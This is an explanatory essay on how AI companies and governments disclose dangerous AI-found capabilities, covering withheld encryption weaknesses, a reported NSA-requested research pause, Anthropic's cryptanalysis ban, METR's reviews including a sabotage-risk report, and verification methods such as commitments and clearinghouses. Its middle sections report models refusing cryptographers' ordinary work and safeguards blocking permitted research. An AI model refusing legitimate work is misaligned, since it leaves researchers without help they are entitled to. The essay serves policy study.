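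Defenders did not finish their work in time either. In August OpenAI thought that a reliable detector of machine-written text would probably have to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. In November its own detector caught about 95 per cent of GPT-2's output. OpenAI said it published the full model partly to help others build better detectors, so withholding the weights had also slowed work on detection.

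The report ranked potential misusers in three tiers, with state-sponsored groups at the top. If two students could replicate GPT-2 in six months, a government with a serious AI programme could have done so too. Students could not afford to train one of today's leading models, so withholding weights should now delay poorly funded actors for much longer. There is less reason to expect a long delay for a large state, which can pay for the computing.

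### A model of rediscovery

The value of a few months of secrecy depends on how long the repair takes. Suppose a company finds a weakness that a rival would like to exploit. The rival would find it on its own after R months, or could exploit it E months after the company published the details. Defenders would finish a repair T months after publication. If the company withholds the details, fewer people can help, and the repair takes S months longer.

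The period of exposure runs from the rival's first chance to attack until the repair is complete. It lasts T − E months if the company publishes and T + S − R months if it does not. Withholding therefore shortens exposure when S < R − E, meaning that the repair time publication would save is less than the extra time the rival would need without it.

In this illustration, the rival needs nine months to find the weakness on its own, or one month to exploit a published account of it. A repair takes 12 months after publication.

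| Decision | Rival can attack from | Repair complete | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Month 1 | Month 12 | 11 |
| Withhold, when publication would save 6 months | Month 9 | Month 18 | 9 |
| Withhold, when publication would save 10 months | Month 9 | Month 22 | 13 |

The threshold is 9 − 1, or eight months, so withholding is better if publication would save defenders six months and worse if it would save them ten. The formula assumes some exposure under either policy. If defenders could finish before the rival attacked in both cases, exposure would be zero and the policies would tie. The formula also treats every month of exposure as equally harmful and assumes that the rival can attack as soon as it finds the weakness.

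The calculation depends on what the rival already knows, which the company may be unable to check because a state that has found a flaw has good reason to keep quiet about it. In the example where publication saves six months, a rival that already knew the secret could attack for 18 months if the company withheld it and 12 if it published. If the chance that the rival already knew is more than one in four, publication gives the shorter expected exposure. The risk of theft also favours publication, because a secret stolen after four months does not give nine months of protection.

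A company can also announce a weakness without giving the details, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with weaknesses in encryption in December 2026. Compared with saying nothing, this shortens the period of exposure only if it hastens the repair by more months than it hastens the rival's discovery. Leaving out the details gives a rival less information to use, but it may also leave defenders unsure what to repair.

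### Why the strongest rival loses the least time

Secrecy delays some attackers longer than others. The next example still assumes that repair takes 12 months after publication and 18 months under secrecy. Each attacker's abilities are invented but plausible.

| Attacker | Months to find it alone | Months to exploit a published account | Months exposed if published | Months exposed if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
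| Leading state | 3 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 15 |
| Smaller state | 12 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Criminal group | 24 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Withholding detail protects people from the criminals and the smaller state but leaves them exposed to the leading state for three and a half months longer. A company that kept quiet because of China could therefore make its customers less safe from China, while making them safer from attackers it had hardly considered. A lone amateur might be unable to exploit even a published account, in which case secrecy would make no difference unless the company would otherwise have published a working attack program.

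Severity can change the overall judgment for or against withholding. Suppose a leading state does ten units of harm per month and the criminals do one. The extra three and a half months of access that the state gains from withholding would cause 35 units of harm, while the eight months of protection from the criminals would prevent only eight. But if publication would speed up the repair by only two months, withholding would shorten the state's access by half a month and prevent five units of harm. That might justify a short period of secrecy even against a very capable rival.

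Several well-equipped groups had replicated GPT-2 within six months, which fits the prediction that secrecy delays capable actors least. But a state that is strong overall can be slow in a particular field. China's Kimi K3, for example, was much weaker at hacking than at coding. Withholding a specialised hacking method might therefore delay China for longer than its overall lag in AI capability suggests.

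The prediction that secrecy delays weaker actors longest is less certain, because they can wait for somebody to publish a model that makes the discovery for them. If an open-weight model could find the flaw and write the attack after nine months, the criminals in the example would have nine months of access under secrecy, compared with eight after publication. How long an American company's silence delays criminals may then depend on when a Chinese developer releases its next model.

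## The encryption weaknesses withheld in December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not tell the public which kinds of encryption were affected or how they had found the flaws. A software patch cannot repair a weakness in the mathematics, so organisations have to replace the affected method, and there are too many organisations to warn privately.

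Much of today's encryption is secure only because certain mathematical problems seem too hard to solve in a useful time. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of splitting very large numbers into their prime factors, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a problem about points on a curve. A large quantum computer could solve both, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved post-quantum replacements. Two of the most important, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

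### Private reports and a public warning

The US government was already pushing for these replacements. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order from June 2026, warned that adversaries might store American data and decrypt it once they had a quantum computer.

Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed that they found the weaknesses "in recent months" and promptly told the government, but have given no dates. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government and the companies began talking privately in the summer, but names no source.

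The public first heard of the findings on 2 December from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American systems. The NSA (2026) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that, alongside quantum computing, these discoveries presented "a significant threat". It did not name the companies or the systems.

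Other official statements that day were calmer. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes a joint statement in which the NSA, the cyber defence agency CISA and the White House cyber office said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

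These messages are compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but readers could not tell how serious it was or how soon it might arrive. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. People were already nervous because of rumours that AI was close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

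Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement three days later. The White House circulated it along with a statement from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security.

### What the companies disclosed and withheld

The table compares what the two companies disclosed in the joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website, with what they left out.

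| Subject | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers at each company found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models | The methods, the exact dates and the names of the models |
| Target | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet | The names of the algorithms |
| Kind of flaw | Weaknesses in the underlying mathematics that have always existed | A description of the mathematics, and whether both companies found the same flaws |
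| Severity | No immediate threat to the public | The time, money and computing power an attack would need |
| Remedy | A move to NIST's post-quantum standards, which do not share the weaknesses | The evidence that they do not share them |
| The companies' own plans | Migration by the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier | When the companies think an attack could become practical |

The companies said openly that they would not publish their methods or exact dates. They did not mention the other missing details.

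Some of the withheld information may already be public. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) says that the New York Times identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern on 7 December. If so, rivals know where to look, but defenders relying on the official statements still do not know what to replace first.

### The reported pause and the NSA's denial

The government's influence over the research is much less certain than the existence of the weaknesses. On 6 December, VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. VandeHei writes that some intelligence officials feared China could steal it, and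 that it was unclear whether every company had agreed to stop.

A Reuters article published the same day, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous people who said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. They said Google's research had practically stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters' questions.

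The two sources also described rules that the NSA was considering. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, ordinary customers would be less able to use AI to search for weaknesses, and the NSA would see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has come closest to discussing the arrangement publicly. In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he said the government was right to decide that it should determine "who sees what when". His remark supports the claim that officials are directing how the work proceeds, but it does not confirm a pause.

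On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). By Grubbs's account, the agency denied wanting to slow technological progress and said it was working with AI companies to protect their research and staff from foreign spies. That denial does not rule out a temporary halt to one kind of research.

The NSA has given foreign espionage as a reason for its involvement, but the specific fear that China would steal this research comes from VandeHei's unnamed sources. The fear is plausible, because in September the NSA and other agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation. But distilling a model is different from stealing unpublished mathematics, and nobody has publicly presented evidence that anyone tried to steal these findings.

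### New limits on customers

Anthropic publicly tightened its rules on the day of the NSA's denial. CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption* (2026) reports that the company banned customers from using Claude to develop better ways of breaking widely used encryption or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The ban took effect immediately, and Anthropic added new safeguards to Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that AI's mathematical abilities were improving rapidly and "our safeguards need to keep pace".

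The ban still allows customers to add encryption to an app or look for bugs in cryptographic code. It applies even to members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved organisations and individuals do security work Claude would otherwise block, such as testing whether an attack works.

Grubbs reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested a broader restriction the same day, which would reserve certain dangerous AI capabilities, including the ability to break encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories.

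### The lattice papers as a contrast

By contrast, Anthropic had published another set of encryption findings a few days earlier, on 30 November. These papers on lattice cryptography included a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The attack raised questions about the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the replacements that the NSA was about to recommend more urgently. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run.

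*How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) explains that Anthropic had shown the findings privately to several cryptographers in November. On the day Anthropic published them, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of well-known cryptographers, released an assessment. The panel concluded that the new attack would need more computation than attacks already known against the two standards, and it advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography.

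Other experts could then check this reassurance. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of the field, wrote four days later that the attack would require quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions". She added that it did not weaken systems based on unstructured lattices, a related family of problems.

Even this disclosure caused alarm before the details came out. On 26 November, Nature published a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough, and a cryptic social media post directed people to the panel's new website, which promised a statement. Knodel notes the irony that creating a group to give measured advice fuelled the speculation. She thinks journalists and commentators should have waited for the papers, and that responsible communication sometimes requires waiting.

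The lattice papers show how quickly specialists can settle a question when they have the mathematics, but they do not show that Anthropic could safely have published the other findings. A company can safely publish an impractical attack, and the cryptographers who saw the papers in November had time to establish that the lattice attack was impractical.

### The case for withholding the details

Officials and companies had good reason to fear a rival state in particular. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Intelligence agencies can intercept and store far more messages than criminals can, and a diplomatic secret may keep its value for decades.

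Post-quantum cryptography cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. If the weaknesses allow an attacker to decrypt stored messages, publishing the method could expose years of them at once, even after every organisation had replaced its encryption. The reason for secrecy might therefore last much longer than it does for ordinary software flaws, where it largely disappears once everyone has installed the repair.

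Defenders also need less detail than usual, because they can move to the new standards without knowing which old algorithm is weak. The NSA's advice was specific enough to act on. The agency told organisations to list everything that uses vulnerable cryptography, buy products that meet the new standards, and plan for equipment they cannot update. It was particularly concerned about the digital signatures that devices use to check their built-in software, because replacing these can mean replacing the hardware.

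The best reply is that the companies themselves doubt the weaknesses will stay secret. They wrote that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third developer with a good enough model might too. This evidence would be stronger if both companies had found the same weakness, but they have not said whether they did.

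### Goldwasser's distinction

The companies support their testing of encryption by citing *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, which Goldwasser (2026) published the day before their statement. They repeat its argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and then announce that they are keeping their methods secret.

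Goldwasser supports being careful about how researchers disclose a discovery when people need time to assess a weakness and reduce the danger, but she opposes slowing discovery itself because confidence in encryption comes from repeated attempts to break it. A company that keeps looking for weaknesses but reports them privately would be following her advice.

Anthropic's ban does not fit her advice, and the reported pause would not either. According to the company's announcement, which Grubbs quotes, the new safeguards also block research into attacks on the post-quantum replacements. An outside cryptographer apparently could not use Claude to extend the lattice research Anthropic had published eight days earlier. Governments are telling everyone to rely on the replacement standards, so people need to find any remaining weaknesses soon. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the review group,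 wrote that researchers must put "considerable resources" into attacking today's assumptions.

One reply to Goldwasser is that delaying an adversary can be useful even if nobody can stop it. A pause that gave banks another year to replace their encryption would have done some good even if China later found the same weakness. Her argument also applies to the secrecy she accepts, because an adversary that will eventually find the weakness itself will not need the companies' methods. Goldwasser also has a commercial interest, since she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which her article discloses.

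### Public research and the NSA's power

Large technology companies and independent experts both objected to research controls, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026). Grubbs makes the most detailed academic case against the controls. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but thinks broad restrictions would be a catastrophe for public research, and says that models have begun refusing to help with his colleagues' ordinary work.

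In the short term, Grubbs expects the restrictions to hinder the response to the new weaknesses. Engineers could use AI to understand a flaw, find the systems it affects and design replacements, but a safeguard that cannot distinguish this work from an attack will block it. Later, he expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while start-ups and independent researchers go without. He also expects some academics to move to Europe, others to join AI companies and do research that is effectively secret, and talented foreign students to study elsewhere.

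Anthropic expects its safeguards to affect fewer than six in every 100,000 sessions on Claude Opus. But cryptographers make up a tiny share of Claude's users, so those sessions could still include much of their work. Anthropic admits that the safeguards may block some permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory.

A stronger reply to Grubbs is that a company cannot easily tell a professor from a spy, and a model that finds a break for one will find it for the other. Cryptographers also made progress for decades without AI. But identity checks could solve part of the problem of telling users apart, and Anthropic already runs them for other security work. It has not publicly explained why approved researchers cannot have supervised access.

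Grubbs also worries about who would control the research. He writes that the NSA could "win the next Crypto War without firing a shot", referring to earlier fights between the agency and academics. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the American think tank ITIF, gives two examples. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption system whose keys government agencies would hold. Matt Blaze, who later published the master-key attack on locks, found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually abandoned the plan. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had secretly worked to weaken encryption, including by influencing a NIST standard for generating keys. NIST later withdrew the algorithm.

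Castro concludes that limiting the search for weaknesses would leave American people, companies and government agencies more exposed. The history he recounts is good evidence that outside researchers catch mistakes and abuses that the government misses or hides, but it is weaker evidence about what to do with a flaw in a system that millions of organisations already use and cannot quickly replace.

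The NSA still has a conflict of interest. It breaks codes, so unknown weaknesses in foreign communications are valuable to it, and the rule Reuters describes would let it see them before most defenders. The agency's influence over AI in general is also growing. Defense One (2026) reports that the NSA's director decides which systems count as "covered frontier models" under a voluntary programme that gives the government access to models before release. VandeHei writes, again without naming sources, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

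The NSA did warn the public, and VandeHei reports that it acted sooner than the companies expected. An agency that wanted only to exploit the weaknesses would have had good reason to stay silent. But the warning came months after the reported start of the private talks, and outsiders cannot tell whether the agency used the weaknesses in the meantime.

### How much time a pause would buy

In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that halting the work at the three leading companies would gain between a few months and a year or two. He supports letting the government decide, and would accept a pause if the consequences of a cryptographic break were bad enough. He rejects security expert Christopher Soghoian's claim to Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math", arguing that governments have restricted some kinds of mathematics for decades.

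His estimate depends on how far behind China is. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates of only 90 days. Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Chinese open-weight models to make the discoveries after six to nine months, and Mowshowitz's own guess is closer to 12 months. Counted from October 2026, when Anthropic reportedly stopped, these estimates mean Chinese developers would catch up between January and October 2027.

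Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have moved their own systems by the middle of that year. The US government's deadline for federal agencies is 2030, which Otto reports was moved forward from 2035. Even on the slowest of these estimates, China would catch up at least two years before that deadline. But the estimates mostly reflect general ability, and Chinese models could be further behind in the relevant mathematics.

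Mowshowitz thinks the main drawback of a pause is that if the leading companies stop looking for weaknesses, nobody will know in advance what will break or when. Officials will then find it harder to persuade others to prepare. Meanwhile, the companies continue to train stronger models, so encryption keeps getting easier to break, and several systems might fail in quick succession once somebody resumes the work. A pause also offers little protection against the theft of model weights, since a thief with the right model could repeat the research.

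The US government may still be learning about new weaknesses. Grubbs cites a Financial Times report from 4 December that the NSA had asked the companies to confine further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. If such teams are still working, officials would continue to receive warnings and a thief would have fewer places to look, but other countries, companies and academics would depend on the NSA to tell them what it learned. Continued work by these teams would be hard to reconcile with the virtual standstill that one of Reuters' sources described.

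Mowshowitz also doubts that China would use a break to cause visible chaos. He expects it to spy quietly, and perhaps to steal model weights and other secrets from American AI companies. That would be seriously harmful, but defenders might not notice it for years, so they could not easily tell whether a pause had prevented it.

### What a vague warning can and cannot do

The warning of 2 December prompted Google and Mozilla to speed up their move to stronger encryption, and eight large technology companies supported the NSA's call. The warning worked without technical detail largely because post-quantum standards already existed; without a known remedy, people would have had nothing useful to do in response.

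The vagueness of the NSA's warning also misled people about which encryption was weak. Otto's article that day linked the warning to Anthropic's lattice papers, which were about the new encryption standards, not the older systems they were replacing. A reader who believed this might sensibly have delayed moving to the new standards, the opposite of what the NSA wanted. Goldwasser wrote on 4 December that the two sets of findings were separate, and the companies confirmed this the next day. Officials could have made this clear at the start without revealing much, because the NSA had already said that the discoveries affected systems in current use.

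The cost of an attack is the most important missing fact for judging who is dangerous. If breaking one key needed months on a national supercomputer, rival intelligence services would be almost the only concern, and they would save the attack for valuable targets. If it needed a few thousand dollars of rented computing, criminals could attack banks and ordinary people too. The assurance that there is no immediate threat could be true in either case, as long as nobody else has the method yet.

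Outsiders also cannot tell whether a foreign government already knows about the weaknesses. If one does, secrecy could do more harm than good. The companies and the NSA can estimate this risk better than the public, but they may not know either.

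## Ways to let outsiders check claims without publishing the details

A company that announces a danger without giving details is asking people to trust it. They cannot tell whether the danger is real or whether the company is mistaken, advertising its model or avoiding scrutiny. Security researchers had this problem with Anthropic's 2025 report on Chinese espionage, and most people still have it with the encryption weaknesses of December 2026.

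A company's warning is weaker evidence of danger the more likely the company would have been to issue it anyway. Suppose a reader first puts the chance of a serious danger at 20 per cent. If the company would warn in 90 per cent of cases where the danger is real and 60 per cent of cases where it isn't, its warning raises the reader's estimate only to about 27 per cent. If an evaluator who has seen the evidence would confirm 90 per cent of real dangers but only 5 per cent of false ones, the evaluator's confirmation raises the estimate from 20 per cent to about 82 per cent without revealing the details to the reader. The size of this gain depends on how rarely the evaluator confirms false dangers, and therefore on the evaluator's skill and independence.

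### Redactions and omissions

In the simplest method, a company writes a full report, removes the sensitive passages, marks each gap and gives a reason for it. Readers then know that something is missing, but they can't judge the reason unless somebody else has read the original.

An outside reviewer can assess a company's redactions, as METR did for Anthropic in March 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerns the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR considered the scope of the redactions, whether the stated reasons for them were right, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with Anthropic.

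Anthropic had removed five passages, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for the fifth. METR thought these reasons were broadly fair, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. METR would have added operational security as a reason for removing the fifth. It concluded that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm.

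Outsiders can deal with a marked gap in a company's report more easily than with a fact left out without any marking. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse on it than reported. Anthropic's report contained no marked gap that would have alerted readers to this.

Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether its models could automate research had no specific redactions for METR to review. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in the survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it would probably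 have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

An outside evaluator can investigate the claims itself instead of checking a finished report. The company gives the evaluator access to its records and staff, and the evaluator reaches its own conclusions and drafts a report. The company then removes what it considers sensitive, and the evaluator publishes the rest with a note on what is missing.

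METR investigated Anthropic in this way from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who held around 15 interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the staff saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves.

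The unreleased models affected the result. The internal scores make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

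METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and state whether they depended on redacted material. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

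According to METR, Anthropic wanted to remove confidential material that might help other AI companies speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the same reason, adding that the details were commercially sensitive, and accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Hostile states are not among the reasons given. A method that would help a Chinese developer would also help OpenAI or Google, and Anthropic has an ordinary commercial reason to hide it from all of them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of this secrecy protects the public rather than the company's lead.

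### How the August report understated the acceleration

METR had also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa writes that Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

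METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but many readers would have imagined a much lower number. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That phrase would have revealed nothing about Anthropic's methods, so the need to keep them secret does not explain the choice of words.

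The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### How independent an invited evaluator can be

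Anthropic set many of the terms of METR's work and could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

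In October Anthropic began giving six METR evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

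Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors some governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank supervisors work for the state and a bank cannot send them away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees, some with close social ties to people at AI companies. It refuses payment but accepts free use of the models, worth a good deal of money. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to investors in Anthropic.

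Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR is no meaningful check. In November, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic's account of its own progress, weeks before the company sold shares to the public. But as Gyges argues, the bank comparison fails because nothing would stop a company from replacing a critical evaluator with a friendlier one.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra thinks published evidence lets outside scientists recognise a weak investigation, so publishing more of it would make weak investigations harder to get away with. It also lets companies copy each other's safety practices, which they find legally and socially awkward to share in private.

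A detailed public account of how a company trains its models could also help competitors build stronger ones, which Anthropic wanted to prevent. METR's November assessment fell well short of Cotra's standard, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report. He wants Congress to demand the full version.

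### Telling only the government

A company can also report a finding to a government agency and let the agency decide what to tell the public. The agency checks the claim using its own specialists and classified information, then warns whoever it thinks needs to know. This suits subjects such as nuclear weapons, where the company may not be allowed to see the evidence.

The public learns only what officials choose to announce, which in the United States has been very little. In November 2026 The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information on its framework for testing AI models. If outsiders don't know what the tests cover or what counts as failing, they can't tell whether official silence about a model means that it passed, that officials didn't test it, or that officials want to use what they found.

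Private reporting is also the wrong safeguard against misuse by the government that receives the report. People in other countries have even less reason to rely on it, because they use the same software but cannot vote for, sue or question that government's officials.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

In coordinated disclosure, the usual practice for software flaws, people who report a flaw privately often give the program's maker a deadline, commonly about 90 days, after which they publish the details anyway. The deadline puts pressure on makers who would rather ignore the problem.

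O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a similar system for dangerous abilities in AI models. A finder, such as a developer or an independent researcher, would report the evidence to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", meaning the agencies and companies able to respond. The defenders would have as much time as possible before the public heard anything.

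In one scenario, a developer finds before release that a model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and AI companies use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. In another, someone improves an open-source biological design tool so that it meaningfully helps people design pathogens. Nobody can withdraw the tool, but governments can track progress in the field and gradually develop countermeasures.

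Software flaws are easier to manage through a clearinghouse because each program usually has a maker who can repair it. A dangerous AI capability has no single owner and may not be fixable, so there is no natural date for publishing the findings. Without a fixed deadline, a clearinghouse could keep them secret indefinitely. Its collection of dangerous findings would also be a target for foreign intelligence services.

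Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Companies afraid of legal liability might send the coordinator too many trivial reports, while others might report nothing if they doubted the law would protect them. The proposal also built on reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

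### Fingerprints and challenges

A company can use a hash function to prove later that it knew something today, without revealing it now. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, which serves as the file's fingerprint. Even a small change to the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint.

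Suppose a company has found a flaw and written a description of it, *m*. It takes these steps:

1. It chooses a long random number, *r*, and keeps it secret.
2. It joins *r* to *m*, calculates the fingerprint *h* = *H*(*r*, *m*), where *H* is the hash function, and publishes *h* with a date.
3. After defenders have repaired the flaw, it publishes *r* and *m*.
4. Anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that it matches.

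The random number *r* stops people from working out *m* by guessing. Without *r*, if *m* only named one of 20 encryption methods, a rival could quickly calculate all 20 fingerprints and see which one matched. Including *r* means the rival would have to guess that too.

When a company publishes a document's fingerprint, the public at first learns only that the company has committed itself to some document. Once the company reveals the document, anyone can check that the company has not rewritten its claim to fit later events. This helps settle who found something first, or whether a warning was honest. But the fingerprint does not show that the document is true, so it gives nobody a reason to act before the company reveals the contents.

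A company could also cheat by publishing fingerprints of 100 different predictions and revealing only the one that came true. To prevent this, it would have to number every fingerprint and promise to reveal all of them by a fixed date.

Outsiders can test a claimed ability straight away by setting a new problem that only somebody with that ability could solve. The company returns the answer without explaining its method. If a company said it could break a type of encryption, cryptographers could create a fresh test key and ask for the secret number that unlocks it. If it said a model could find software flaws, an evaluator could hide new ones in unpublished code and count how many the model found.

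This works only if the company can carry out the attack with a reasonable amount of time and computing power. A mathematical weakness that would take a year of supercomputing to exploit may be important, but nobody can demonstrate it quickly. Rivals can also learn from a successful public demonstration how strong the capability is, and may decide to invest in it. The company could avoid that by letting a trusted evaluator set the challenge in private, but the public would then again have to trust the evaluator.

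### Reporting biological tests without the recipes

The dangerous parts of a biological test are usually the questions, the laboratory procedures and the model's answers. Most of what a reader needs to judge the test is other information, such as how many people took part, what they already knew, how long they had and which resources the comparison group could use.

In 2025, after consulting 23 experts, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it explain what threat a test represents, how they built and graded it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, how humans or other models scored, and how the result affected their decisions. They can report nearly all of this without publishing anything useful to an attacker.

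Anthropic published the average number of critical errors from its trials with biologists, along with the change in its limit for concern. This let readers question the limit without having seen a laboratory plan.

Even if a developer fully describes how it graded a test, readers can't tell whether the hidden questions were too easy or had little to do with real attacks. Specialists with permission to see a sample could check this and publish their opinion of its difficulty and relevance. Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse for omitting the number of participants in a trial, because that number does not help a competitor build a model.

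### What Anthropic showed of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 combined several of these methods. Roughly 50 organisations got access to the model, including Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services and the security company CrowdStrike. Many of them make the software in which the model had found flaws, so they could fix it before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic published a selection of results, but not the model or the details of most of the flaws.

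The published examples included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Mythos had also produced 181 usable attacks from flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with two for Anthropic's previous leading model. Anthropic reported that its security contractors agreed with the model about how severe the flaws were in 89 per cent of 198 cases.

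*Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, approves of Anthropic's caution but calls the evidence "a highlight reel". It mainly criticizes Anthropic for not publishing how often Mythos reported nonexistent flaws. Independent researchers had found that similar models could detect nearly every real flaw but also report nonexistent but plausible ones in code that programmers had already fixed.

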